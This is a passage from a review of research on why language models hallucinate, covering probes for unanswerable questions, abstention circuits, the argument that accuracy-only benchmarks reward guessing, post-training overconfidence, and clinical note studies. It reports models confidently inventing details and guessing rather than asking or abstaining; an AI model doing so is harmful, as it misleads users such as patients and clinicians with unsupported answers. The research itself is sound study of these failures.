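A few studies have looked for signals that depend on the whole question instead of on a name. Ferrando and colleagues found one in an earlier Gemma chat model, a feature that was more active before wrong answers than before right ones. If one wrong and one right answer were picked at random, the feature would be more active before the wrong one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In ordinary text, it responded to statements that something was undisclosed, such as a news report that the cause of a fire was still under investigation. The feature seems close to a detector of missing facts, but the test questions were all about named films, songs and cities, so the result may not extend to general prompts.

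In *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) tested three open models on questions that lacked context, such as who was president in 1989, and on clear counterparts, such as who was president in Russia in 1989. Probes on the models' internal values distinguished unclear questions from clear ones with 91% to 97% accuracy. Much of the signal was in one to three neurons (individual internal values). Changing three of these neurons made Llama 3.1 8B abstain on about half of the unclear questions it had answered before. In Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, changing a single neuron had this effect on 12% to 24% of them.

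Of these experiments, this one most resembles a general prompt with a missing fact, but the high accuracy may be misleading. The clear questions contain extra words, often a place or a date, so a probe could do well by detecting those words or the length of the question. The signal also appeared in the first few layers, where a model has done little to process meaning. Changing the neurons did alter the models' behaviour, but the researchers chose the direction of the change by comparing questions the models had declined with questions they had answered. That direction may therefore reflect a general tendency to decline as much as recognition that a place is missing.

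*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines why a model may answer a question even when it carries internal signs that the question is unanswerable. Just before the first word of the reply, the researchers took the model's highest score for a token that would start an answer and subtracted its highest score for a token that would start an abstention, such as the beginning of "I don't know". If this margin is positive, the model leans towards answering. In one example the margin was 3.25, which makes the leading answer token about 26 times as likely as the leading abstention token (e^3.25 ≈ 26).

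Researchers tested ten open models on questions with no definite answer, questions about passages that didn't contain the answer, and multi-step questions with a needed document removed. The margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions, but it was still positive for 27% of them (11% for the best model and 41% for the worst). The sign of the margin matched what the model went on to do about 98% of the time.

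Nguyen and colleagues then searched for the components responsible, and found that a median of about 5% of attention heads and MLPs mattered. Those that pushed towards answering tended to act in earlier layers than those that pushed towards abstaining. When a model answered an unanswerable question, the later push was too weak to reverse the earlier one. Amplifying the abstaining components up to threefold cut the share of unanswerable questions that the models answered from 30% to 20%, but raised the share of answerable questions that they declined from 32% to 42%.

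The division of the model's parts into two opposing groups is probably too neat. Removing the parts that supposedly promote answering made the models answer more often, because those parts also help distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones. Nguyen and colleagues call the problem a failure of control rather than of knowledge, but a margin that differs on average doesn't prove that the model had information indicating that it shouldn't answer in each case where it answered wrongly. There is some evidence that it often had such information. When they trained a small classifier on the activity of the parts they had found, it correctly decided whether to answer 81% of the time, 12 points more often than decisions based on the models' own margin.

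Other work also separates detecting a problem from acting on it. The post *abstention geometry knowledge and behaviour are dissociable* reports that Llama 3.1 8B represents whether a question has an answer separately from its tendency to abstain. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), pushing three models' internal values in an "unknown" direction raised abstention by 18 to 44 percentage points on questions they had got wrong with high uncertainty, but by only 2 to 5 points on questions they had got wrong with confidence. Strong default details may behave like the confident errors, since a model that makes 98% of its sarcoidosis patients women shows little uncertainty about gender. However, the steering experiment used factual questions, not general prompts.

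*Dr. No* (2026) found that, in models that take images, the features useful for inducing abstention mostly captured mismatches, such as a question that didn't fit the picture. They were less useful when the question fit the picture but the correct answer was missing from the options. That may limit their use for general prompts, which often contain no contradiction to detect. For example, a question about how much prednisone to give a dog can leave out the dog's weight and still make sense.

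## Why training leaves the guessing in place

Models often carry some internal information about whether a question has an answer, and post-training could in principle teach them to use it, yet they mostly answer anyway. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al.) gives two reasons. Pretraining produces errors even if the training text contains none, and developers then judge models by tests that reward guessing over admitting ignorance.

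### From judging text to generating it

The first part is a proof that generating valid text is at least as hard as recognising it. Take a finite set of plausible texts and divide it into valid ones, V, and errors, E. All of the training text is valid. Now imagine a yes-or-no exam on whether a text is valid. The examiner draws half the items from the same source as the training text and picks the other half at random from E. Any language model can serve as a classifier for this exam. A text counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and otherwise it counts as an error. Kalai and colleagues prove that

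err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

On the left, err is the probability that the model generates an error. On the right, err_iiv is the share of exam items that the classifier gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), and |V| is the number of valid texts. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between how often the model's output scores above the 1/|E| threshold and how often text from the training source does.

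The proof treats the two kinds of exam mistake separately. The first is an error that scores above the threshold. The model generates each such error with a probability of more than 1/|E|, but the error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the exam, so it is more than twice as frequent in the model's output as on the exam. The second is a valid text that scores below the threshold. A calibrated model generates low-scoring texts, as a group, as often as they occur in the training source. But there are only |V| valid texts, and each low-scoring one has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they can make up at most |V|/|E| of everything the model generates. The rest of the low-scoring output must be errors.

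For a birthday the model has never seen, the bound is almost exact. One date is right and 364 are wrong. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date. It is therefore wrong about the valid half of the exam, and err_iiv is 0.5. Because no date is above the threshold, δ is 0 and the bound is 1 − 1/364, or about 99.73%. The model's true error rate is 364/365, which also rounds to 99.73%.

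A model that always writes "I don't know" makes no errors, but it doesn't violate the bound because its δ is large. All of its output scores above the threshold, while most of the training text gives a date and scores below it. Ordinary pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a nonzero δ could predict its training text better by scaling the probabilities of all high-scoring texts up or down together. So the errors result partly from the model fitting its training text well.

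### Facts that appear only once

The size of err_iiv depends on whether the facts follow a pattern, as spelling does. For facts without a pattern, such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues replace err_iiv with the singleton rate, which is easier to count. It is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

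The idea comes from Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. A birdwatcher whose last 100 sightings include 20 species seen only once should expect roughly a 20% chance that the next bird will be a new species. Similarly, if a large share of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the model will probably be asked about many people whose birthdays it never saw, and its guesses at those birthdays will almost always be wrong.

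"About 20%" hides some corrections. With sr for the singleton rate and |E_c| for the number of wrong answers to question c, the full result is

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

and it holds with a probability of at least 99%. For birthdays, the second term is about half a percentage point. The third is about 12 points with a million training examples but only half a point with a billion. A calibrated model's guaranteed minimum is therefore about 8% in the first case and 19% in the second.

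In the *Nature* version of their paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) report that follow-up experiments by Miao and Kearns largely support this relationship. However, it sets only a minimum error rate. Books and papers tend to be mentioned many times, so their singleton rate should be low, yet models have often invented references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

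### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Post-training could teach a model to decline when it has no answer, but most tests discourage this. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose the antibiotic prompt appears on such a test, with an answer key taken from the patient's record. The best guess, a urinary infection, is 35% likely to be right, so guessing earns 0.35 points on average and declining earns 0. If a wrong answer loses one point, the same guess earns 0.35 − 0.65 = −0.30 points on average, so declining scores higher.

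Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target, t, in the question itself. The model is instructed to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. A guess with probability p of being right then scores p − (1 − p)·t/(1 − t) on average, which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t.

| Confidence target t | Cost of a wrong answer | Average score of a 35% guess |
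|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.35 |
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.30 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.60 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −5.50 |

(The 2025 version misprints the cost for t = 0.75 as 2.)

Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues looked at gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a 10-point scale on which "I don't know" could score below a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

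This kind of scoring can reverse a comparison between models. Kalai and colleagues ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and declined the rest. By accuracy, o4-mini ranks higher despite making almost four times as many errors. If a correct answer earns a point and an error loses one, o4-mini averages −0.56 and GPT-5-mini −0.05. When both models were told to guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate, at 21.8% to 20.2%.

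These figures show that common tests favour guessing, but they don't show how much of any model's guessing the tests cause. Developers also train models on people's rankings of answers, and people who can't check an answer may prefer a definite one. To separate these influences, someone would have to train the same model under different grading rules.

### How models respond to a stated penalty

Confidence targets can only work if models adjust to them. Kalai and colleagues tried several targets on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and the models abstained more as the target rose. But when the penalty for a wrong answer was 3 or 9 points, all four averaged below zero, the score they would have gotten by declining every question.

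The same experiment tested a simple safeguard, in which a model answers twice and declines if the answers disagree. Under ordinary scoring, the safeguard looked harmful because it cut Gemini's accuracy from 71% to 61%. With a stated penalty of one point per error, it raised Gemini's score from 0.46 to 0.55. So whether a developer adopts a safeguard can depend on the grading rule. This safeguard would probably miss many default details, though, because a model with a strong default gives the same unsupported answer twice.

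Small models hardly respond to the size of the penalty. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a confidence target of 0.75, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the target from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, though a higher target should increase abstention. The target had little effect even when Moon gave the models the probability that their answer was right. The mention of abstaining apparently caused the increase, so a high abstention rate doesn't prove that a model is responding to the risk of a wrong answer.

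Some grading has changed. Kalai and colleagues point to the "net score" in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, which adds a point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer. This is equivalent to setting a target of 0.5 on every question, so the 35% guess would lose points on average. The *Nature* paper still concludes that most popular benchmarks favour guessing, although it examined the leaderboards in mid-2025. None of these schemes gives a point for asking the user what is missing.

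### Where the theory stops

The classification proof does not cover general prompts. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, a user asks about phones, meaning land lines, and gets an answer about cellphones. Their definition of an error depends only on the prompt and the response, so this answer doesn't count as one. They suggest extending the theory to include "hidden context", which is information outside the prompt that determines whether an answer is right. A patient's actual infection is hidden context. Given the same prompt, "a urinary infection" would have to be valid for one patient and an error for another.

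The grading argument also applies here because its proof allows any uncertainty about the answer key. On an ordinary test, a guess about the antibiotic therefore scores better on average than "I don't know", whether the model failed to learn the answer or the prompt left out the fact that determines it.

To extend the classification theory, the set of valid responses would have to depend on the missing fact z as well as on the prompt x. The error rate would then be an average over the possible values of z, weighted by P(z | x), how often each one is true when people send that prompt. If the model always commits to one value, its error rate cannot be lower than

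1 − max_z P(z | x)

The minimum for the antibiotic prompt is 65%. More training text can lower the minimum for birthdays by repeating them, but it can't lower this one. The extension would also need to recognise prompts with no hidden target. If a teacher wants an invented patient with sarcoidosis, many ages are valid, so the minimum is zero.

A third requirement is to let the model ask. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) traces this idea to Paek and Horvitz, whose 2000 system estimated the probability of each thing the user might mean, then acted or asked depending on which had the higher expected benefit. *CAPTURE* (2026), a study of AI agents that remember users' preferences, proves a rule of this kind for decisions to accept, reject or ask. The agent should ask when its risk of error without asking exceeds the burden of asking, measured as a fraction of the harm of an error, plus the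 chance that the user's reply is wrong. If asking is a tenth as bad as an error and 5% of replies are wrong, the agent should ask whenever the risk is above 15%. The antibiotic prompt has a risk of 65%, so the agent should ask. The proof assumes that replies are equally reliable in every case, which is unlikely for questions as different as a dog's weight and a patient's diagnosis.

*PassiveQA* (2026) also chooses between answering, asking and abstaining, and it assumes that the risk of an incorrect answer is proportional to how incomplete the information is. The paper offers no statistical validation of this assumption, which seems doubtful as a general rule. The questions about the neighbour's bird and the antibiotic each lack one fact, but the best guess is wrong 10% of the time for the bird and 65% for the antibiotic. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) separates the possible meanings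 of a question from its possible answers and has a model assign a probability to each meaning. These probabilities could stand in for P(z | x), but they may reflect the model's defaults more than what users usually mean.

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) come closest to a theory of defaults in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They write the model's answer as a sum over hidden ways of reading the prompt, and prove that the reading more common in training prevails if the prompt does not shift the balance between readings. That condition describes a general prompt well, but their test prompts contain a deciding fact. For example, when someone asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, many models recommend walking, although the car has to be there. On 500 everyday questions of this type, error rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek. These failures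 are closer to knowledge overshadowing, since the model fails to use a fact that the user supplied. None of these papers extends the classification bound to hidden context.

In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) tested what models do when a question leaves out the fact that decides its answer. They took 142 factual questions and removed the person or thing each one was about. For example, a question about which tribe Geronimo led became "Of which tribe was this chief?" They kept the original answer key, so the correct answer depended on information the models couldn't see. Five open models asked for clarification or declined in 33.7% of cases and answered the rest. Of those answers, 52.0% were wrong, compared with 39.1% for the complete questions.

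The models rarely signalled that they were guessing. Only 5.7% of their answers to the shortened questions included an assumption or a note that something was missing. Wrong answers contained a hedge such as "I think" about as often for shortened questions (27.3%) as for complete ones (22.3%). However, wrong answers made up a slightly smaller share of all replies to the shortened questions (34.5%, against 38.5% for complete ones), because the models often asked a question or declined to answer. The models were right in 48% of the answers they attempted, which suggests that many shortened questions still contained clues.

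The grading argument predicts this behaviour, but the study didn't vary how the models were trained, so it can't confirm the cause. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that models can identify ambiguous questions when asked to judge them but rarely ask for clarification when answering. Giving them retrieved documents made them even less likely to ask.

### How post-training can narrow the guesses

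Training that rewards definite answers can raise the probability a model gives its top answer without making that answer correct more often. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The base model's probabilities closely matched how often its answers were correct, but the match was worse after reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that adjusts a model to earn higher scores.

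Moon found a similar change in smaller open models by comparing successive stages of post-training. Overconfidence, measured as the probability of the chosen option minus accuracy, was 9.3 percentage points higher after training on preferences than after the stage before it, which trained the models on example responses. The comparison covers only four related training recipes, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

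Some of this loss may be easy to reverse. Moon cites a 2022 finding by Kadavath and colleagues that models trained on human feedback looked miscalibrated until the researchers adjusted a single temperature setting. That suggests post-training had exaggerated the differences in probability between answers more than it had changed their order.

A slight preference among human raters for familiar-sounding text, called typicality bias, could have this effect. Preference training usually maximises a reward while penalising departures from the starting model. The best solution gives each response a probability proportional to

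π₀(y | x) · exp(r / β)

where π₀ is the starting model's probability, r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. For a general prompt, the raters can't tell which infection is right. Suppose, then, that the reward differs between answers only by α·log π₀, a bonus for typical text of strength α. The new probabilities are proportional to π₀ raised to the power 1 + α/β. If α equals β, this has the same effect as halving the temperature. If α is four times β, the probability of a urinary infection rises from 35% to 65%. So even a small bonus can have a large effect if the penalty is weak. The derivation gives the consequence of such a bias, but not how strong the bias is in real rankings.

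In the extreme case, called mode collapse, a model produces only a small part of the range of valid responses. Finished models have strong defaults, but Parikh's survey didn't include the same models before post-training, so it can't show how much those defaults come from post-training and how much from the original training text. The comparisons of metaphors about time have the same limitation.

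Narrowing a model's range of outputs can reduce errors about ordinary facts. Kalai and colleagues cite theoretical work by Kalavasis and colleagues and by Kleinberg and Mullainathan showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or miss part of the valid range. With a general prompt, however, narrowing can raise accuracy only to the rate at which the most common answer is correct.

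Overconfidence also makes confidence targets less effective. Suppose a model assigned a 98% probability, in line with OLMo's vignettes, to a real sarcoidosis patient being a woman when it had no other details about the patient. It would answer even at a target of 0.9, despite the stated 9-point penalty for a mistake, because its estimate exceeds the target. But only about 64% of American patients are women, so it would average 0.64 − 0.36 × 9 = −2.60 points.

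Post-training doesn't have to weaken calibration. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a model trained with rewards based on many risk thresholds. On hard mathematics problems, its stated confidence closely matched its accuracy, while the accuracy of the Qwen3 model without this training hardly varied with confidence. This is some evidence that the choice of reward matters, as the grading argument implies, though mathematics problems normally state all the facts needed to solve them.

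### Whether hallucinations are inevitable

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. A program could avoid them by answering from a database and a calculator and replying "I don't know" to everything else. It would have a large δ, because it would decline to answer far more often than people do in its training text. A model must give up calibration in this sense to avoid errors, but miscalibration alone doesn't prevent them. A model that always wrote "a urinary infection" would also be miscalibrated, and it would still be wrong 65% of the time.

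Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that even an uncalibrated model will very probably hallucinate if it makes enough statements that are absent from its training data. Adding data does not solve this as long as the model keeps producing new statements. Their proof assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, so the model cannot infer new facts from those it has seen. Under that assumption, a model that has read that Tweety is a penguin has no more reason to write that Tweety can't fly than that it can.

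In *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) make a broader argument from the theory of computation. They number all possible models and all possible prompts, then define the correct answer to each prompt as something other than the answer given by the model with the same number. Every model therefore gets at least one prompt wrong, however much its developers train it. They also use the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever finish running. No algorithm can solve it for every program, so a model that must answer yes or no will be wrong infinitely often, but this proof doesn't cover models that can decline to answer.

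Being wrong on infinitely many prompts need not matter in practice, because those prompts can together be very rare. There are infinitely many prompts longer than a million characters, for example, but almost nobody sends one. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept that models will hallucinate on infinitely many prompts, but prove that good enough training data and a suitable algorithm can make the probability of a hallucination as small as desired. The proof makes no assumptions about how language works, so it may require far more data than any developer could collect.

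For a general prompt, the result depends on which replies count as acceptable. Suzuki and colleagues assign each prompt one set of acceptable replies, whichever patient the user has in mind. If the acceptable reply to the antibiotic prompt is that the reason isn't given, a model can learn to give that reply from enough examples. If the examples name an infection instead, more examples will teach the model which infection is most common, but it will still be wrong about 65% of the patients.

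## How these completions differ from errors on specific prompts

A model can also name the wrong infection when the patient's record states the right one. The sentence may look the same in both cases, but the cause is different. Most research on hallucination concerns prompts that determine the answer, such as trivia questions and documents to summarise, so its error rates and remedies may not apply to general prompts.

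### Missing knowledge and missing facts

A model may answer a trivia question wrongly because it lacks the knowledge, or it may have the knowledge and still answer wrongly. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) separated these cases in three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They collected six answers to each question, one by always taking the most probable token and five by sampling at a temperature of 0.5. They counted the model as knowing the answer if all six were right and as not knowing it if all six were wrong. On TriviaQA, a widely used question set, the models knew the answers to about 66% of the questions and did not know the answers to about 30%, and the few remaining questions had a mix of right and wrong answers.

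The researchers then took the questions whose answers a model knew and asked them again after a different introduction. Some introductions imitated a nervous user or contained typos, while others only asked for accuracy. The models got 3% to 14% of these questions wrong. Llama 3.1 8B had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox when the prompt asked for truthful and "meticulously accurate" responses.

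To check whether the two groups of errors differed, Simhi and colleagues adjusted the models' internal values in the direction that distinguished right answers from wrong ones. This adds no facts, so it should help only where the model already has the answer. On TriviaQA it corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known questions and 5% to 7% of the errors on unknown ones. The gap supports the distinction, but since some errors on unknown questions were also corrected, six wrong answers don't prove that a model lacks the knowledge.

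A general prompt is a third case, because the fact is in neither the prompt nor the model. The six-answer test can't detect this case. Suppose a model is asked for the gender of a real sarcoidosis patient and puts 98% on "woman". It will very likely give that answer all six times. The test will then classify the answer as known if the patient is a woman, and as a gap in the model's knowledge if the patient is a man. The second result wrongly implies that more training could have supplied the fact.

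Weaker defaults would cause less confusion. With the antibiotic probabilities used earlier, about three-quarters of patients would fall in the in-between group, which Simhi and colleagues set aside. But some of the errors they attributed to missing knowledge may come from underspecified questions. Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle classed at least 16% of the questions in each of four standard test sets as underspecified.

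### Five points of comparison

The table compares a birthday the model never saw, Greenland's national animal, and the right prednisone dose for a dog of unstated weight. Errors about facts stated in the prompt also belong in the middle column, although *HACK* tested only stored knowledge.

| | Model lacks the fact (birthday) | Model has the fact but errs (Greenland) | Prompt omits the fact (dog's dose) |
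|---|---|---|---|
| Does a correct answer exist? | Yes, one | Yes, one | One for each possible weight |
| Could the model have known it? | Yes, with other training data | Yes, it already did | No |
| What does a checker compare the output with? | A reference work | A reference work or the supplied source | The prompt, then the actual dog |
| Do repeated runs agree? | Often not | Often, but a new wording may change the answer | Yes, if the default is strong |
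| What repairs the fault? | Training or looking it up | Better wording, or a check against the source | Asking, looking in the dog's records, or abstaining |

The sarcoidosis prompt fits none of these columns if the user wants an invented patient, because there is then no single correct age.

The model had no way to determine the dog's weight, but it could have learned that the dose depends on weight. As in the Arctic fox example, it had enough information to produce a good reply, either a question about the weight or a dose per kilogram, but it produced a confident "20 mg" instead. The model can't give the right dose without the weight, but that doesn't explain why it gives a specific dose at all.

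The boundaries also depend on the system around the model. If an assistant can search the vet's records for the dog's weight but makes the weight up, it has failed to look. In an app without access to those records, a model given the same prompt can't look the weight up. A web search helps with the birthday but not with the dog, because it can only return the dosing rule or some other dog's dose.

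A common way to detect hallucination is to check whether a model's answers agree between runs. This works when a model that lacks a fact guesses differently each time, but it works less well for errors the model makes with confidence. In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues found that 9% to 43% of errors on known questions were confident ones, depending on the model and the measure of certainty. These errors were also more persistent, with Llama's overlapping by about 26% under two different introductions, compared with 5% for randomly chosen errors. Methods that abstain when certainty is low did well on average but much worse on confident errors. For the same reason, they would miss invented details that a model strongly favors by default, although *HACK* did not test prompts with a missing fact.

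### Error rates when the prompt supplies the facts

When a model has a full source to work from, unsupported claims can be rare. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had a model write clinical notes from 25 transcripts of primary-care consultations. They used 18 combinations of prompt and workflow, which produced 450 notes with 12,999 sentences. Two doctors compared every sentence with the transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. The transcripts did not support 191 of the sentences, or 1.47%. The doctors rated 84 of these as major, meaning they could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected.

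The doctors also looked for relevant information missing from the notes. They found 1,712 omissions among 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%) and rated 286 of them as major, more than three times the number of major hallucinations. A prompt such as "Describe a patient with sarcoidosis" can't lead to this kind of error, because it gives the model no source to omit information from.

The hallucination rate averaged 1.47% but varied widely between the 18 set-ups. In one, the model broke the transcript into short facts and then wrote the note from them. This set-up produced 54 hallucinations, more than a quarter of the total, while an earlier one with a structured prompt had produced nine from the same 25 consultations. Asgari and colleagues considered the increase too large for the extra step to be useful, so they did not assess its clinical safety. The step may have failed because a short fact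 loses the context that showed who said it or what it referred to.

Fabrications were the most common type of hallucination, and most appeared in the note's plan section. This fits the idea that a prompt can be specific about one thing and general about another. A prompt may include a transcript of the whole consultation, but if the doctor never discussed follow-up, the transcript has no details for the follow-up text that the template calls for.

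### The letters with no detected hallucinations

Awan and Raza (2026) found an even lower rate in *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters*, a study of the letters in which American doctors ask an insurer to approve a treatment before the patient receives it. They wrote 45 fictional cases and had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each write a letter for every case. The prompt gave the patient's age, sex and insurance plan, the diagnosis and its code, the requested drug and dose, and every earlier treatment with its result. Awan and Raza confirmed no clinical hallucinations in the 135 letters.

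But they read only five letters closely for inventions. Even if 45% of all the letters had contained one, five letters picked at random would have had about a 5% chance of containing none. Automatic scoring covered the rest, and the manual audit of those scores looked only for marks that were too low. Awan and Raza expect more fabrication when records are incomplete, because the model would have to fill gaps from its training.

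Some details in the letters went beyond the prompt. About half of the letters by Claude and Gemini included billing codes for the treatment, which are separate from the diagnosis code in the prompt. The study recorded whether these codes were present but not whether they were right. Claude also asked for a specific period of approval in 12 of its 45 letters, though the prompt did not list one. Default details could enter an otherwise well-supported letter in these places, but the search for hallucinations did not focus on them.

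Awan and Raza also deliberately left out the insurer's reasons for refusing such requests. Many insurers, for example, pay for an expensive drug only after cheaper ones have failed. In 16 cases with a rule of this kind, Claude's letter fully addressed it 15 times, Gemini's 14 times and GPT-4o's eight times. Such rules were common enough in training data for a model to know them without seeing them in the prompt. All three letters fell short in only one case, about knee injections, where insurers have different rules and don't publish them consistently. A model can therefore sometimes supply a fact the prompt leaves out, and it can recover conventions more easily than details of one patient.

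A model can still get diagnosis codes wrong when the prompt describes a specific case. According to HMP Global Learning Network's *Large Language Model Shows Promise for Nephrology Prior Authorization Letter Drafting*, ChatGPT-5 used correct diagnosis codes in 79.3% of letters for 29 kidney cases, and valid references in 93.1%. Most of the coding errors involved the stage of kidney disease or contradictions between diagnoses.

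### Faulty reasoning about known facts

Errors on specific medical prompts often come from putting facts together wrongly. *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) tested 11 models on seven tasks. Doctors who reviewed the remaining hallucinations traced 64% to 72% of them to mistakes about causes or timing rather than gaps in knowledge. For example, a model might blame a rash on a drug the patient started a week later, even though the record contains both dates.

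Two other results from the study point the same way. Asking models to reason step by step reduced hallucinations in 86.4% of comparisons. Models with extra medical training did worse than general-purpose ones, with a median of 51.3% of responses free of hallucinations against 76.6%, so medical training alone was clearly not enough. (The specialised models may also have been weaker overall, which would account for part of the gap.)

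Step-by-step reasoning can do more when the prompt contains the relevant facts, such as putting a drug and a rash in the right order. It can't work out a dog's weight if the prompt doesn't provide the information. In the sarcoidosis vignettes, the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 over-represented Black patients even more than GPT-4 had. Intermediate steps don't always help with specific prompts either, as when an attempt to break consultations into short facts failed.

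### When the prompt contains a false detail

Omar and colleagues (2025) tested prompts that supplied an invented detail rather than omitting a real one. Across 300 vignettes, each with one invented detail, models elaborated on it in 66% of cases. A prompt that urged caution reduced this to 44%.

In these vignettes, the user supplies a false detail and the model builds on it. An instruction to use only information from the prompt suits a summary of a consultation, but it would help little here because the false detail is in the prompt. A checker who compared the completion only with the vignette might also count the detail as supported. Someone has to compare the vignette with medical knowledge to catch the error. The fix is to correct the user, because adding more facts about the patient would leave the false one in place.

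### Why these rates are not comparable

The 1.47% hallucination rate for clinical notes is a share of sentences, while the mirage rates of over 60% for absent images are shares of replies, so comparing them doesn't show that leaving out the facts makes hallucination about 40 times more common. The notes averaged about 29 sentences. If hallucinations were spread independently, about 35% of notes would contain at least one (1 − 0.9853^29 ≈ 0.35). Real errors tend to cluster, so the true share of notes is probably lower, but it could still be many times larger than 1.47%.

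The studies also differ in how they chose prompts and what they counted as errors. Every vignette used by Omar and colleagues contained a trap, so the 66% figure doesn't estimate how often models go wrong with ordinary patients. The doctors who checked the notes counted any sentence without support in the transcript, while *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models* counted only errors that could affect a clinical decision, which would probably exclude an invented occupation.

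A fair comparison keeps the model and the question the same and removes only the fact. Sadi and colleagues did this with their shortened questions, such as the one that no longer named Geronimo. In 469 cases, the same model answered both versions. Removing the subject turned 97 right answers into wrong ones and 20 wrong answers into right ones. Correctness did not change in the other three-quarters of cases, partly because some shortened questions still gave the answer away and partly because the models had already answered many of the complete questions wrong.

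The effect varied widely between models. Among the answers each model attempted, errors rose from 41.7% to 60.0% for Gemma 3 27B but only from 40.7% to 43.5% for Nemotron 3 Super. Specialist questions were harder than general ones, but removing the subject increased the odds of an error by about the same factor in both groups, as expected if missing knowledge and missing facts were separate sources of error. However, 142 questions are too few to rule out a modest interaction.

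### Concrete wording and specific content

Early research on prompts looked mainly at style. For *Exploring the Relationship between LLM Hallucinations and Prompt Linguistic Nuances*, Rawte, Priya and colleagues (2023) gave 2,500 tweets about news events to 15 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and had crowdworkers mark hallucinated sentences in the output. The researchers scored each prompt for readability, formality and concreteness. The formality score rises with nouns and articles and falls with pronouns and verbs. Concreteness is the average rating of the words on a scale from 1 to 5, with a high score for "apple", which people can see and touch, and a low one for "justice".

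Formal and concrete prompts tended to produce fewer hallucinations, but the results for readability were mixed. Rawte and colleagues called the study preliminary, and most of the models are now obsolete. The tweets also differed in subject, so the study can't show that rewording a given prompt would have helped. And a concretely worded prompt can still lack specific details. For example, "How much prednisone should I give my dog?" omits the dog's weight.

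The study's illustration mixes the two kinds of error. A model was asked who owned the ships in the Boston Tea Party and answered that British companies did. Asked in the improved prompt which American merchant owned the *Dartmouth*, it named Francis Rotch. The new wording was more concrete, but it also supplied the fact the model had got wrong, that the owner was American.

*What Makes a Good Query?* (Watson, Cho and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study that looked at specificity directly. The researchers used a language model to label 369,837 questions from 13 test sets for features such as vagueness, negation and rare words. GPT-4o then answered six paraphrases of each question, and the researchers sorted the questions into three levels of risk by how many of the six answers were hallucinated.

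Lack of specificity had an odds ratio of 2.38 for landing in a riskier category. If a specific question had a 50% chance of landing there, an otherwise identical vague one would have about a 70% chance. Excessive detail was also associated with higher risk, but its odds ratio of 1.28 would raise the 50% chance only to about 56%. Rare words, which often confuse people, made little difference.

These are correlations in one model, and the labels came from a language model too. The researchers scored answers against a reference answer, so a sensible response to another reading of a vague question, such as GPT-4o's "Leicester City", could count as a hallucination. Some of the extra risk may therefore come from this scoring method.

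"Specificity" also doesn't cover every kind of missing fact. *No One Size Fits All* (2026), which uses similar categories, classifies "Tell me about history" as ambiguous but a request to find a paragraph in an absent document as a "mismatch". In the data from Watson and colleagues, questions with a mismatch were riskier on average, but the association became slightly negative after adjusting for other features. These categories overlap too much for any one coefficient to show the effect of adding a missing fact.

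### When more detail makes things worse

Adding detail to a prompt generally reduces invention if the detail is true, the answer depends on it, and the model uses it. The dog's weight is true and affects the answer, and the model usually uses it. In knowledge overshadowing, the model fails to use a detail, as when it names Kim Jong Un despite the word "singer" in the prompt. Stating a patient's race and age without attaching the scan adds details that the answer doesn't depend on, and doing so led Claude and GPT-5.4 to invent diagnoses that they had mostly withheld before.

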